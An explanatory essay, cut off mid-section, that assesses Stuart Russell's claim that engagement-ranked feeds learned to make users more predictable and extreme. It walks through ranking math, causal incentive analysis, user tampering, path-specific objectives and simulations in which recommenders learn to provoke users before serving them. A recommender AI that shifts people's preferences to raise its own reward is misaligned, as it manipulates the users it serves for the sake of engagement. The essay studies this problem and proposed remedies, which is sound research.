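# Did engagement algorithms make social media users more predictable and more extreme?

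## The claim and how an engagement-ranked feed works

A social media feed is an ordered list of posts. On most large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), software called a recommender system orders the posts separately for each user. It selects them from a pool too large for anyone to look through, usually without a search query. The dominant method, engagement-based ranking, orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Critics have blamed this method for many social problems, notably political polarization.

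Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, made one version of the criticism in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He used social media to illustrate what can happen when people give a machine a badly chosen objective. He argued that algorithms built to maximize clicks learned to make their users more predictable, which often meant making them more extreme. Part of this claim is mathematical, but the rest is about what happened to billions of people and needs a different sort of evidence.

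### Russell's argument

Content-selection algorithms typically aim to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item the system shows. Russell writes that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people what they already like to click on. A system can keep sending a predictable user items that the user will probably click, which brings in more revenue. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. He concludes that the algorithm, "like any rational entity", learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its own reward. Among the consequences he lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. He ends by asking what a really intelligent algorithm could do, which is the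 question he told the story to raise.

The conclusion that engagement algorithms make users more politically extreme depends entirely on the premise that extreme people are easier to predict. The algorithm's objective has no political component, and a user who reliably clicked on every cricket video would serve it just as well.

Russell repeated the argument in the 2021 Reith Lectures, a BBC radio series. *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research center he co-founded, says he was the first computer scientist to give them. Computing's *Social media*, a trade-press report, quotes him as saying in the lectures that the algorithms "are not very intelligent" and "don't even know that humans exist or have minds", and that more sophisticated ones could manipulate people far more effectively.

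Russell explained the mechanism more fully on a World Economic Forum podcast soon after the lectures. He said the algorithm represents a person as a click history, perhaps the last 100 or 1,000 items shown and whether the person clicked on each. Training produces a "policy", a rule that uses this history to select the next item, and favors the policy with the highest long-term click rate. According to Russell, maximizing that rate means sending people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", through hundreds of small nudges a day. He thought polarization was a by-product that the companies had not intended, and he said that makers of clickbait and disinformation had exploited the process.

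On the same podcast, he was much more guarded about the evidence than in the book. Asked how AI drives polarization, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies hold the relevant data. He called the available data sets suggestive but not conclusive, and said the claim that algorithms had learned to manipulate people came from "the mathematical models that we built".

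The premise that platforms maximize clicks needs qualifying. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, Russell recalled an online exchange in which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, told him that Facebook had stopped using click-through years earlier because it was the wrong objective. Russell took this as an admission that a company had put a wrong objective into a powerful system, and it was. But it also means that by 2019 at least one of the largest platforms was maximizing something else. Russell regards time spent on a platform as "basically the same thing" as clicks. For his argument it may be, provided that some kinds of user spend more time there than others and that a system can turn users into those kinds.

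### How a feed is built

Most commercial recommenders share one general design. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis whose contributors include engineers at several large platforms, describes it in simplified form. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a similar account in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

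After moderators and automated filters remove posts that break the platform's rules, a fast, rough program narrows a pool of up to billions of items to between a few hundred and a few thousand candidates. A slower, more accurate model then separately estimates the probability that the user will like each candidate, comment on it, share it, or watch it to the end. Narayanan describes these estimates as based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. The model measures similarity mainly by past behavior, and platforms have a lot of data on it. By Narayanan's rough calculation, someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

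The system next multiplies each probability by a weight, which the company's staff choose, and adds up the results to get a score. Posts appear in order of score, with some adjustment to keep a single poster or topic from filling the screen. Many systems also add signals unrelated to engagement, such as the credibility of a news source.

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a like counts 1 point, a comment 5 and a reshare 10. These numbers are invented, though company papers, leaks and published code reveal some of the real ones. The table gives the responses a model predicts from one reader for every 1,000 times the feed shows her a post.

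| Post | Likes | Comments | Reshares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 12 | 2 | 0 | 12 + 10 + 0 = 22 |
| Report on the town budget | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 + 0 + 10 = 14 |
| Angry post about the other party | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 + 15 + 10 = 30 |

The angry post goes first, then the photo, then the budget. If every response counted 1 point instead, the scores would be 14, 5 and 9, and the photo would lead. The reader and the model's predictions about her are the same in both cases.

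The low numbers in the table are realistic. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1 percent on most platforms and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. He thinks recommenders are imprecise about individuals but much better in the aggregate.

Companies use engagement to rank posts because they can measure it for each post. A firm may care about advertising revenue, whether users come back next year, or even civic life, but a program can't choose between individual posts on the basis of those goals alone. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behavior during ordinary use of a platform that its operators think correlates with value to someone. Engagement is therefore a proxy, and it can differ from users' stated preferences, meaning what they say they want to see or value. Platforms survey users about these preferences, but only a small fraction ever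 respond.

Experiments usually compare the engagement-ranked feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The chronological feed is a convenient baseline but not a neutral one. Accounts that post often crowd out those that post occasionally, and a post can still go viral without ranking because followed accounts can share other people's posts.

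### Myopic and planning recommenders

The ranker in the example is a myopic recommender. It picks each item for its immediate expected engagement and ignores any effect on later behavior. Russell instead means a planning recommender, which engineers usually train by reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement over many future steps. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that bring more reward over time.

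A myopic system and a planning system can rank the same three posts differently. Suppose that putting the budget report first would make the reader more interested in local politics, and that this would raise the score of her top post by 1 point on each of her next 50 visits. If we count only the top post, showing the budget report first loses 16 points on this visit (14 against 30), so a myopic system shows the angry post first. A planning system also counts the 50 points gained on later visits, so it shows the budget report first.

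Those future points may come from a change in the reader's tastes, which is a preference shift, or she may have cared about local politics all along and the system has only now detected it. The system's predictions improve in both cases, and its click logs can look much alike. A preference shift can also happen under a myopic recommender, if people grow fond of whatever it keeps showing them. In that case the ranking changed their tastes, even though the system did not select posts for that effect.

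### Six claims in one

Russell's passage reads as a single story, but it contains six claims. Research on the subject has often suffered from treating separate claims as one in this way. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, complain that almost every paper defines the first three of those terms differently.

1. The objective rewards changing users. Theory can settle this without any platform's data, by working out when a system that maximizes clicks would gain from altering the person who clicks; *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) does so with a causal diagram. Simulations then show whether a learning program finds the opportunity.

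2. Deployed systems could pursue that reward. The evidence is in company papers, leaked documents and published code, which show what the systems maximized and how far ahead they looked.

3. They learned to. This is the hardest claim to check from outside. A simulation shows that a program can learn such a strategy in an artificial world, and a design document shows that a real system had the means. Neither shows that the real system did it.

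4. Users changed as a result. The best evidence is a randomized experiment in which some people get the ranked feed and others a chronological one, with surveys before and after. An audit, which records what a deployed system shows to real users or to automated test accounts, bears on this only indirectly, since it measures what people were shown and leaves open what the posts did to them.

5. Users became more predictable. Predictability here means how well a *fixed* model can forecast which items a user will choose, measured on data it has not seen. The model has to stay fixed because a platform's own forecasts improve as it collects more data, even if its users never change.

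6. Users became more extreme. At least two measurements compete for this word. Issue extremity is how far a person's policy positions lie from the middle of a scale. Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth toward their own party and their warmth toward the other, often rated from 0 to 100 degrees. Someone with middling views on taxes may still detest the other side. Surveys over decades show how both have moved in whole populations, but attributing the movement to ranking again takes an experiment.

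Stray and colleagues distinguish polarization, in which political divisions harden across a population, from radicalization, in which a small number of people break with mainstream norms and may turn to violence. A recommender could contribute to radicalization without changing the average user's views, and a survey of average users would probably miss it.

Some of the claims can also be true while others are false. For example, a myopic ranker might make people more extreme even though it has no incentive to do so. The social harm would then be real, but Russell's explanation of it would be wrong.

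### Freitas-Groff's challenge

In April 2021 Zach Freitas-Groff quoted Russell's passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* and asked whether anyone could support it. He accepted in principle that this "can and must happen in a sufficiently sophisticated system", but doubted that it was happening already. He reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain algorithms at the time got from it would be drowned out by random noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already want to click.

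For the invented reader, one extra point per 1,000 showings adds up to a twentieth of a like over 50 visits, which no system could detect in one person's history. But a platform with a billion users can average over many histories, so the part of the objection about noise is weaker than it first looks. The other part still holds, because a system that already earns most of its engagement by matching posts to existing tastes has little left to gain from slowly changing them.

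Freitas-Groff also distinguished changing what people want from telling them what exists. Someone who is introduced to a new YouTube channel becomes more likely to click on its later videos. A recommender can therefore get more clicks by steering people toward channels with many follow-up videos, and their clicks will become easier to forecast. He did not count this as a change in preferences. He read Russell as claiming that algorithms alter what people want even when their information stays the same.

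Freitas-Groff posted the same text to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, as zdgroff (2021), and commenters questioned both points. Ozzie Gooen argued that if news channels change what their viewers want, then a recommender that leads people to such channels probably does too. Freitas-Groff answered that news channels likely have this effect only through long exposure, and that the clicks collected along the way would have to be worth far more to the system than any later change in behavior. Gooen replied that people do spend a lot of time on YouTube. He also thought preferences were hard to separate from information, and gave the example of someone who watches a series of anarcho-capitalist videos and becomes attached to the movement. A commenter called reallyeli offered the simpler explanation that people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks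 shows it to them. This may well make them more radical, but training would probably have produced the same recommender even if extreme content made nobody more predictable. Freitas-Groff also favored this explanation, and said he could not work out why Russell did not.

Freitas-Groff and reallyeli proposed different experiments. To test whether a recommender makes users more predictable, Freitas-Groff would expose one group to it and keep another away, then put both in the same environment and compare how easily their choices could be forecast. To test what the algorithm had learned, reallyeli suggested having it choose between an item users were very likely to click and one they were less likely to click but that would polarize those who did. Freitas-Groff suspected that his experiment would find no effect, and he thought a null result would be interesting only if the researchers had access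 to one of the algorithms Russell was talking about and to platform-scale data.

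## Theory: when maximizing clicks gives a reason to change the user

Whether maximizing clicks rewards a recommender for changing its users depends mostly on the numbers assumed. Changing a user loses clicks over a short enough period, but under fairly mild assumptions it increases total clicks over a long one.

### Recommendation as a decision process

Engineers who train a feed by reinforcement learning usually start from a Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of choices in which each choice affects the next. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a version meant to fit most recent research. It has five parts:

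- **States (S).** A state is the information the system has when it chooses. In a feed this is mainly a record of recent behavior, such as how many items of each category the user clicked in the last hour, six hours and day.
- **Actions (A).** An action is an item to recommend, or a bundle of items.
- **Transition function (T).** T(s, a, s′) is the probability that recommending *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The user's reaction enters here, since a click changes the record.
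- **Reward function (R).** This gives the system a number after each step, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- **Discount factor (γ, gamma).** This number, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A click *t* steps from now is worth γᵗ of a click now.

Training searches for the policy, or rule for picking actions, with the highest expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. If γ is 0, only r₀ counts and the recommender is myopic. A planning recommender has a γ near 1, or adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

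This list leaves out the user's opinions, which Kasirzadeh and Evans argue the model should include. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a platform and clicked on the same three articles about student politics. The system's records of them are identical. But Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos, so Alice is probably more likely to click on an article about federal politics. To account for this difference, Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable, θ (theta), which stands for the interests that a user's past behavior does not reveal.

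They then draw the problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some nodes are decisions or rewards. A recommendation can reach a reward in two ways:

- recommendation → recorded response → reward
- recommendation → later preferences (θ) → later response → later reward

Designers want a system to earn clicks by showing people things they like. But what people read can change their interests (θ), which affect what they click, so the system can also earn clicks by changing those interests.

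A variable on such a path may be worth controlling. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define an *instrumental control incentive* in *Agent Incentives*. Suppose the system shows the post that an optimal policy would choose, but the user's opinions are those that some other post, *d*, would have produced, with everything else unchanged. The system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if, for every optimal policy, such a change would alter the expected number of clicks. In symbols, E[U(X(d))] ≠ E[U], given what the system has observed, where U is the total reward, X is the user's opinions, and X(d) is the opinions that post *d* would produce.

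Everitt and colleagues proved that some set of numbers creates this incentive exactly when the diagram contains a directed path from the decision through X to a reward, so a diagram with no such path rules the incentive out. Even when there is a path, the real numbers may not create the incentive. The method also cannot compare the strengths of different incentives.

A system has a control incentive only over things its decisions can affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. Similarly, a recommender would gain if users arrived with more convenient tastes, but it has no control incentive over those initial tastes.

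None of this requires the program to represent users or minds, which fits Russell's remark that the algorithms don't know humans exist. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that a formal definition of intention has the same graphical criteria as the instrumental control incentive, so someone can use the same diagram to check whether the influence might be intentional.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

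Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* to mean that a recommender shifts a user's preferences because this raises its later reward. They give two definitions because a system may never find an opportunity to do this, even when one exists.

Tampering is **learnable** for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of the hidden preference variables, θ. Such a goal requires a path in the diagram and some influence on θ that would raise the expected reward.

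A recommender **exploits** tampering if and only if its learned policy makes a different recommendation in at least one state from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

A simulation can make this second comparison by retraining the program with the effect switched off, but this can't be done with Facebook's users. The definition is also broader than the word "tampering" suggests. Suppose a recommender that plans ahead avoids clickbait because clickbait makes people distrust the feed. If clickbait had no lasting effect, the same training would have produced a recommender that shows it. Because the two policies differ, the first recommender counts as exploiting user tampering, even though it only avoids annoying people.

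Kasirzadeh and Evans also conclude that practically all leading recommenders that use reinforcement learning can learn to tamper. Their diagram alone doesn't support that conclusion. In all of these systems, recommendations can affect clicks by changing people's tastes, but the gain depends on how readily those tastes change and how much more people click afterwards. Their simulation, in which a program did learn to tamper, assumed that tastes would change and that people would then click more.

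### A worked example

Suppose a user clicks the best item available with probability 0.4 and another kind of content with probability 0.1. After three recommendations of the other content, she develops a taste for it and clicks it with probability 0.7. A steady policy always shows the item she currently likes best. A shifting policy shows the other content for three steps, then keeps showing it once she clicks it more often. The table gives the expected clicks from each policy.

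| Steps | Steady policy | Shifting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.3 + 2.1 = 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.3 + 4.9 = 5.2 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 0.3 + 67.9 = 68.2 |

The shift loses 0.3 clicks on each of its three steps, 0.9 in total, and then gains an extra 0.3 on each later step. Three more steps make up the loss, so the policies tie after six steps. A myopic recommender never starts the shift, because the first step yields 0.1 clicks instead of 0.4. It wouldn't finish a shift already under way either, because the third step also yields 0.1 instead of 0.4.

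Discounting has much the same effect as a shorter horizon. If the steps go on forever, the shifting policy does better when γ³ is greater than one half, or γ is above about 0.79.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, proves a more general result. A user has two possible sets of preferences, and the system can reliably cause a one-way change from one to the other. If the system can get more reward per step on average after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. This is because any reward lost in making the change is fixed, while the gain keeps accumulating.

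Real tastes fade, although the theorem assumes they don't. In the example, fading matters only if it is fast. If the user keeps reverting and the system needs three more recommendations each time to change her taste again, the shifting policy still gets more clicks as long as each new taste lasts for more than three recommendations.

A small gain is a bigger problem because it is hard to detect. If the shift raised her click rate from 0.4 to only 0.41, the system would need 90 further recommendations to recover the same 0.9 clicks. The hour-a-day TikTok user in Narayanan's estimate would see that many in less than a day, so the shift would still increase her total clicks. But a learning program would have to detect a difference of one click per hundred recommendations and trace it to three recommendations made long before. Freitas-Groff had a situation close to this in mind when he doubted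 that algorithms were already changing users to get more clicks.

The example also assumes a passive user. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, and finds conditions under which recommendations no longer directly affect those opinions in the long run. The example's three recommendations would be wasted on such a user.

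An example from Carroll and colleagues shows why it seems odd to count the later clicks as a success. Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy videos, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. But watching one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who always wants them. The system loses 100 points of reward for the first video and gains 100 for each later one, so its total reward is positive from the third step. A recommender that maximizes total engagement scores each response by the user's tastes at that moment, so it counts Bob's original objection once and his new approval every time after that.

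A longer horizon can also remove a reason to do harm. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so in another example from Carroll and colleagues, a one-step system always shows it and a system that plans far enough ahead does not. They note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. Pinterest has deployed rewards for later engagement across several parts of its service, according to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). Whether such rewards encourage influence like that in the clickbait example or the conspiracy example depends on when the gains and losses in engagement occur.

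### Clicks are not predictability

The shifting policy scores higher because the user clicks more. That is different from Russell's explanation, which was that she becomes more predictable. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, which for a yes-or-no event with probability *p* equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss.

A user who clicks on 10 percent of recommendations has an entropy of 0.47 bits per recommendation, compared with 0.88 bits for one who clicks on 70 percent. The infrequent clicker is much easier to predict, since a guess of "no click" is right nine times in ten, and a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. But the infrequent clicker produces only a seventh as many clicks as the frequent one.

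At the engagement rates of real feeds, the two goals conflict. Entropy rises with *p* until *p* reaches one half, and Narayanan's engagement rates for recommended posts are far below that. A system that raised a user's click rate from 1 to 5 percent would make her responses harder to predict, raising their entropy from 0.08 to 0.29 bits.

Some objectives reward predictability directly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by making better predictions, by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Feeds contain models trained for this kind of accuracy, which estimate the chance that a user will click on a post. But the ranker then puts posts with a high estimated chance of a click first,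 so a post that the user will almost certainly ignore goes to the bottom, even though that response is easy to predict.

Russell's point is stronger as a claim about *which* item a user will choose. This is closer to his own account of why predictable users bring in more revenue. Suppose a feed has one slot and two topics, cricket and politics. On any given day a user is in the mood for one of them, and clicks that topic with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.1. If both moods are equally likely and the system cannot observe her mood, it gets an average of (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4 clicks whichever topic it shows. If she wants cricket every day, it shows cricket and gets an average of 0.7. She is equally willing to click on the topic she wants in both cases, so the extra 0.3 comes entirely from being able to predict which topic that is.

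Decision theorists call this extra amount the value of information. A recommender can gain it by detecting her mood, or by turning her into someone who wants cricket every day. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes how detection can work. A temporary campaign shows people content that the system would otherwise have shown them less often, and their responses provide data about tastes that had been hard to learn. Engagement can then stay higher after the campaign because the feed fits those tastes better. A lasting rise in clicks after such a campaign is therefore weak evidence that anyone's preferences changed.

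So if two users have equal appetites, the one whose choice of item is easier to predict is worth more. This is much narrower than the claim that maximizing clicks makes people predictable, and it does not extend to users whose appetites differ. It is easy to choose posts for a partisan who clicks on 30 percent of his own side's posts and nothing else, but he is worth less than the moody user at 0.4. The arithmetic is also the same for politics and cricket. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, which would give a recommender a reason to show posts that provoke strong feelings. That is a conjecture about people, and their theorem does not depend on it or support it.

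### Influence without an incentive

A myopic recommender maximizes only immediate reward, so it has no instrumental control incentive on users' later preferences, which can't affect that reward. Its recommendations can still change what users like.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, raised this objection to the early version of the causal analysis. The word "instrumental" was later added to the term to acknowledge that a system can also influence a variable as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman thought the danger went beyond side effects, because if what a system pursues is statistically related to what it is supposed to leave alone, the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the user on purpose.

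The most interesting content for people with a given outlook might also radicalize them, and a myopic ranker would then show it every time. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes this possibility, which puts in causal terms reallyeli's objection that a recommender can radicalize users without gaining from the change.

Researchers differ over whether to call influence that is only a side effect an incentive. Carroll and colleagues say there is an incentive whenever every optimal policy makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system, which includes side effects. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a later version of the paper by Carey and colleagues, uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for influence that is either instrumental or a side effect. Russell's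 account requires instrumental influence, because he says the algorithm learned to change people in order to increase its reward.

Myopia is also a weaker safeguard than it appears in the worked example. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behavior would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behavior given enough capacity and training. Short-sighted training can hide the incentive to change users, but the incentive is still present. In experiments, they found that an outer training loop, which periodically replaces the worst-performing systems with copies of the best, can reveal it.

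A company runs roughly this kind of loop when it tests rival versions of a feed for several weeks and keeps the one with more engagement. If one version happened to change its users so that they clicked more, the company would tend to select it, even if every version ranked posts only for immediate clicks. The test would have to last long enough for the change in users to affect total engagement.

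### What path-specific objectives would remove

If the problem is that recommendations can increase reward by changing users' preferences, a designer can try to block that path. Kasirzadeh and Evans warn that most remedies for a related problem, in which an agent alters its own reward function, do not apply here. A feed changes the user, who is part of its environment, while its reward function keeps counting clicks as designed. Several of the remedies also require that users' hidden preferences not affect the next state, which is impossible when the state is a record of what people clicked.

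Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the user would have made with her original opinions. A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives an example in which a site suggests five links in turn, and the user leaves the first time she declines one. She clicks cat links half the time. She clicks the first panda link only 40 percent of the time, but after reading about pandas she clicks every later panda link. Showing only panda links therefore gets 2.0 clicks on average, while showing only cat links gets just under 1. A system scored on her original tastes rates every panda link at 40 percent, so it shows cats.

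The model has to predict what the *original* user would click, without learning the effects of earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts offered individually. But according to the same comment, learning from a single post per user would severely limit the training data, and so might make the recommendations much worse.

Farquhar and colleagues generalize the proposal. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by acting on it deliberately. A **path-specific objective** scores each action by the reward it brings through causal paths that avoid the delicate part. To calculate it, designers replace the user's later preferences with an estimate of what they would have been by default. They can take the default from a trusted baseline policy or a known natural trend, or assume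 no change.

Suppose the default in the worked example is that the user's tastes don't change. The shifting policy then earns a total of 0.3 in its first three steps and at most 0.4 per step after that, because a taste acquired from the recommendations does not count. Over 10 steps it scores at most 3.1, compared with 4.0 for the steady policy, and it still trails by at least 0.9 over any longer horizon.

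A system trained this way can still respond to changes it did not try to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, and an ordinary agent pushes him into the river. The path-specific agent takes the long route, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one.

Similarly, a recommender that starts each decision from the user's current tastes can serve an interest in politics that she developed on her own. This partly answers Kasirzadeh and Evans, who worry that a system with an outdated preference model would keep withholding political content that a user now wanted. But a recommender that uses current tastes would just as readily serve an interest that its own earlier recommendations had accidentally created.

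Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger's simulated feed, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation assumes that people become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations caused more drift because they show the same topics more often.

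Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically and face many competing influences, but they call proving stability an open challenge. When effects extend beyond one step, experiments alone also cannot identify how much of the reward came through preferences, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about how preferences evolve.

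Carroll and colleagues doubt that any choice of default solves the problem. If a system must serve the preferences people would have had without it, it gives up changes they might welcome, such as those a good educational assistant brings about. It can also cause changes nobody would welcome. They adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his present ambition will turn him into someone who wishes it had not helped him. They compared eight possible objectives and found that each either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is so cautious that, in many settings, it allows the system only to do nothing.

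## Simulations of recommenders that learn to shift preferences

A causal diagram can show that a recommender might gain by changing its users, but not whether it would learn to do so in training. Researchers can test this in a simulation, where they can repeat the training and inspect preferences that no platform can observe. But they must also program the simulated users, including how recommendations change them. Each result below therefore depends partly on those assumptions and partly on what the recommender learned.

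### Provoking the user first

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time it picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earns 1 point per click. Training draws users at random from five types, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
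| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recommender has no access to these numbers and tracks only how often it has shown each source and how many clicks each one got. Left-wing and right-wing users' preferences change only when they receive an article from the opposite side. Their chance of clicking articles from their own side then rises by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75. The centrist's preferences never change.

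The program used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much total reward will follow from each possible choice. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose its simplest form over the neural-network version common in industry because the simple form provably converges toward the best policy. If the program ended up making harmless recommendations, it would therefore be because those recommendations produced the most reward.

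With a left-wing user, the recommender spends roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles, and learns her type from her responses. In the second quarter it mostly shows her right-wing articles, although she clicks only about one in ten. For the second half it switches to left-wing articles, which she now clicks more often than she did at the start. It does the same for right-wing users with left and right swapped, and shows the centrist user only centrist articles. The recommender also used the three-phase strategy on types of user that were not in its training data.

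Nobody programmed this strategy, and the different treatment of the centrist suggests that the program had learned where provocation works. However, the simulation was built on the assumption that provocation can work at all.

The strategy also gains little. If the strong-left user reaches the 0.75 cap by the halfway point, the second half yields 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 clicks and the first half fewer than 4, for a total of about 15 at best. Showing her left-wing articles all along would yield 30 × 0.4 = 12. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever has done best. It got about as many clicks as the learned policy, perhaps helped by the few opposing articles it showed by chance. They find it worrying that training kept converging on the manipulative policy when a safer one was nearly as good.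 But the small gain is also consistent with Freitas-Groff's doubts about real platforms.

### Without the backlash rule

The simulation's rule that opposing content hardens people's views draws on a 2018 field experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid Twitter users to follow a bot that shared messages from the other political side. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was not statistically significant. The simulation applies the rule equally to both sides. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for a backlash in three large survey experiments and found none.

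If we delete the rule from this simulation, no recommendation can change any user. Showing a right-wing article to a left-wing user then loses clicks and gains only information about her. The best policy is to find out which source she prefers and keep recommending it, which is not user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition.

The results change again under a different rule. If people grow to like whatever they see, at the same rate for every source, the best plan for the strong-left user is to show her left-wing articles from the beginning, which brings the most clicks both now and later. She might end up just as partisan, but a myopic recommender would have treated her in nearly the same way, so planning would explain little of the change. If opposing articles instead made people milder, a planning recommender would gain even less by showing them.

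The simulations still show that a standard learning algorithm will give up immediate reward to shift a user's preferences if that increases its total reward. Experiments on people are needed to test whether it would do so with real users.

### Selection among myopic learners

A program can arrive at such a detour without planning. Krueger and colleagues showed this with an outer loop of selection that periodically replaced the worst 20 percent of programs with copies of the best 20 percent.

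Krueger and colleagues' simplest demonstration is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But a program that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect, and under ordinary training the programs almost always did. When the researchers added selection among a large population of programs, the programs often cooperated. The selection step copied programs with better scores, and those that happened to cooperate scored better because they were receiving the benefits of their earlier cooperation.

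Selection had this effect even when it took place after every step, before cooperation could bring a later reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so tends to be in a good position already. Armstrong and Gorman had warned about this kind of statistical relationship. It also misled a Q-learning program trained without selection. Although that program gave future rewards no weight, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behavior.

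Krueger and colleagues then used the simulated news site that Farquhar and colleagues later reused. The recommender's goal is to predict clicks accurately, so this simulation is the closest to Russell's claim about predictability. Users grow more interested in whatever they see, and they visit more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. As Krueger and colleagues stress, users' tastes and the user base therefore change under any recommender.

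Selection made accuracy improve faster, interests move further, and the mix of users shift sooner. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy isolates the learned part of the drift. In that comparison, selection produced more drift than ordinary training above 60 percent accuracy and less below it. In long runs, a single type of user typically came to dominate the site. This raises accuracy, but a company paid by the click would not want to lose its other customers, so the result applies less well to a feed that maximizes total engagement.

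The paper's proposed remedy is to rotate the programs through separate copies of the environment, so that each program's investment benefits the next one. On a platform, this would mean moving users between rival versions of a feed during a test. Rotation nearly eliminated the problem in the simple games but did not work well on the news site.

### Estimating and penalizing a shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked how a company could detect a harmful shift in users' preferences before releasing a new recommender. Russell co-wrote the paper, and its simulated users closely fit his argument.

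The simulation represents each user's preferences, and each item, as a direction on a circle. The smaller the angle between them, the more the user engages with the item. Users choose partly at random, and how randomly depends on their direction. They choose most consistently at 270 degrees, with a weaker peak at 80 degrees. More consistent users pick the items they like best more often, so they produce more engagement. All users start near 130 degrees. Their preferences then gradually move toward ones that the expected feed would satisfy better, following a rule adapted from an economic model.

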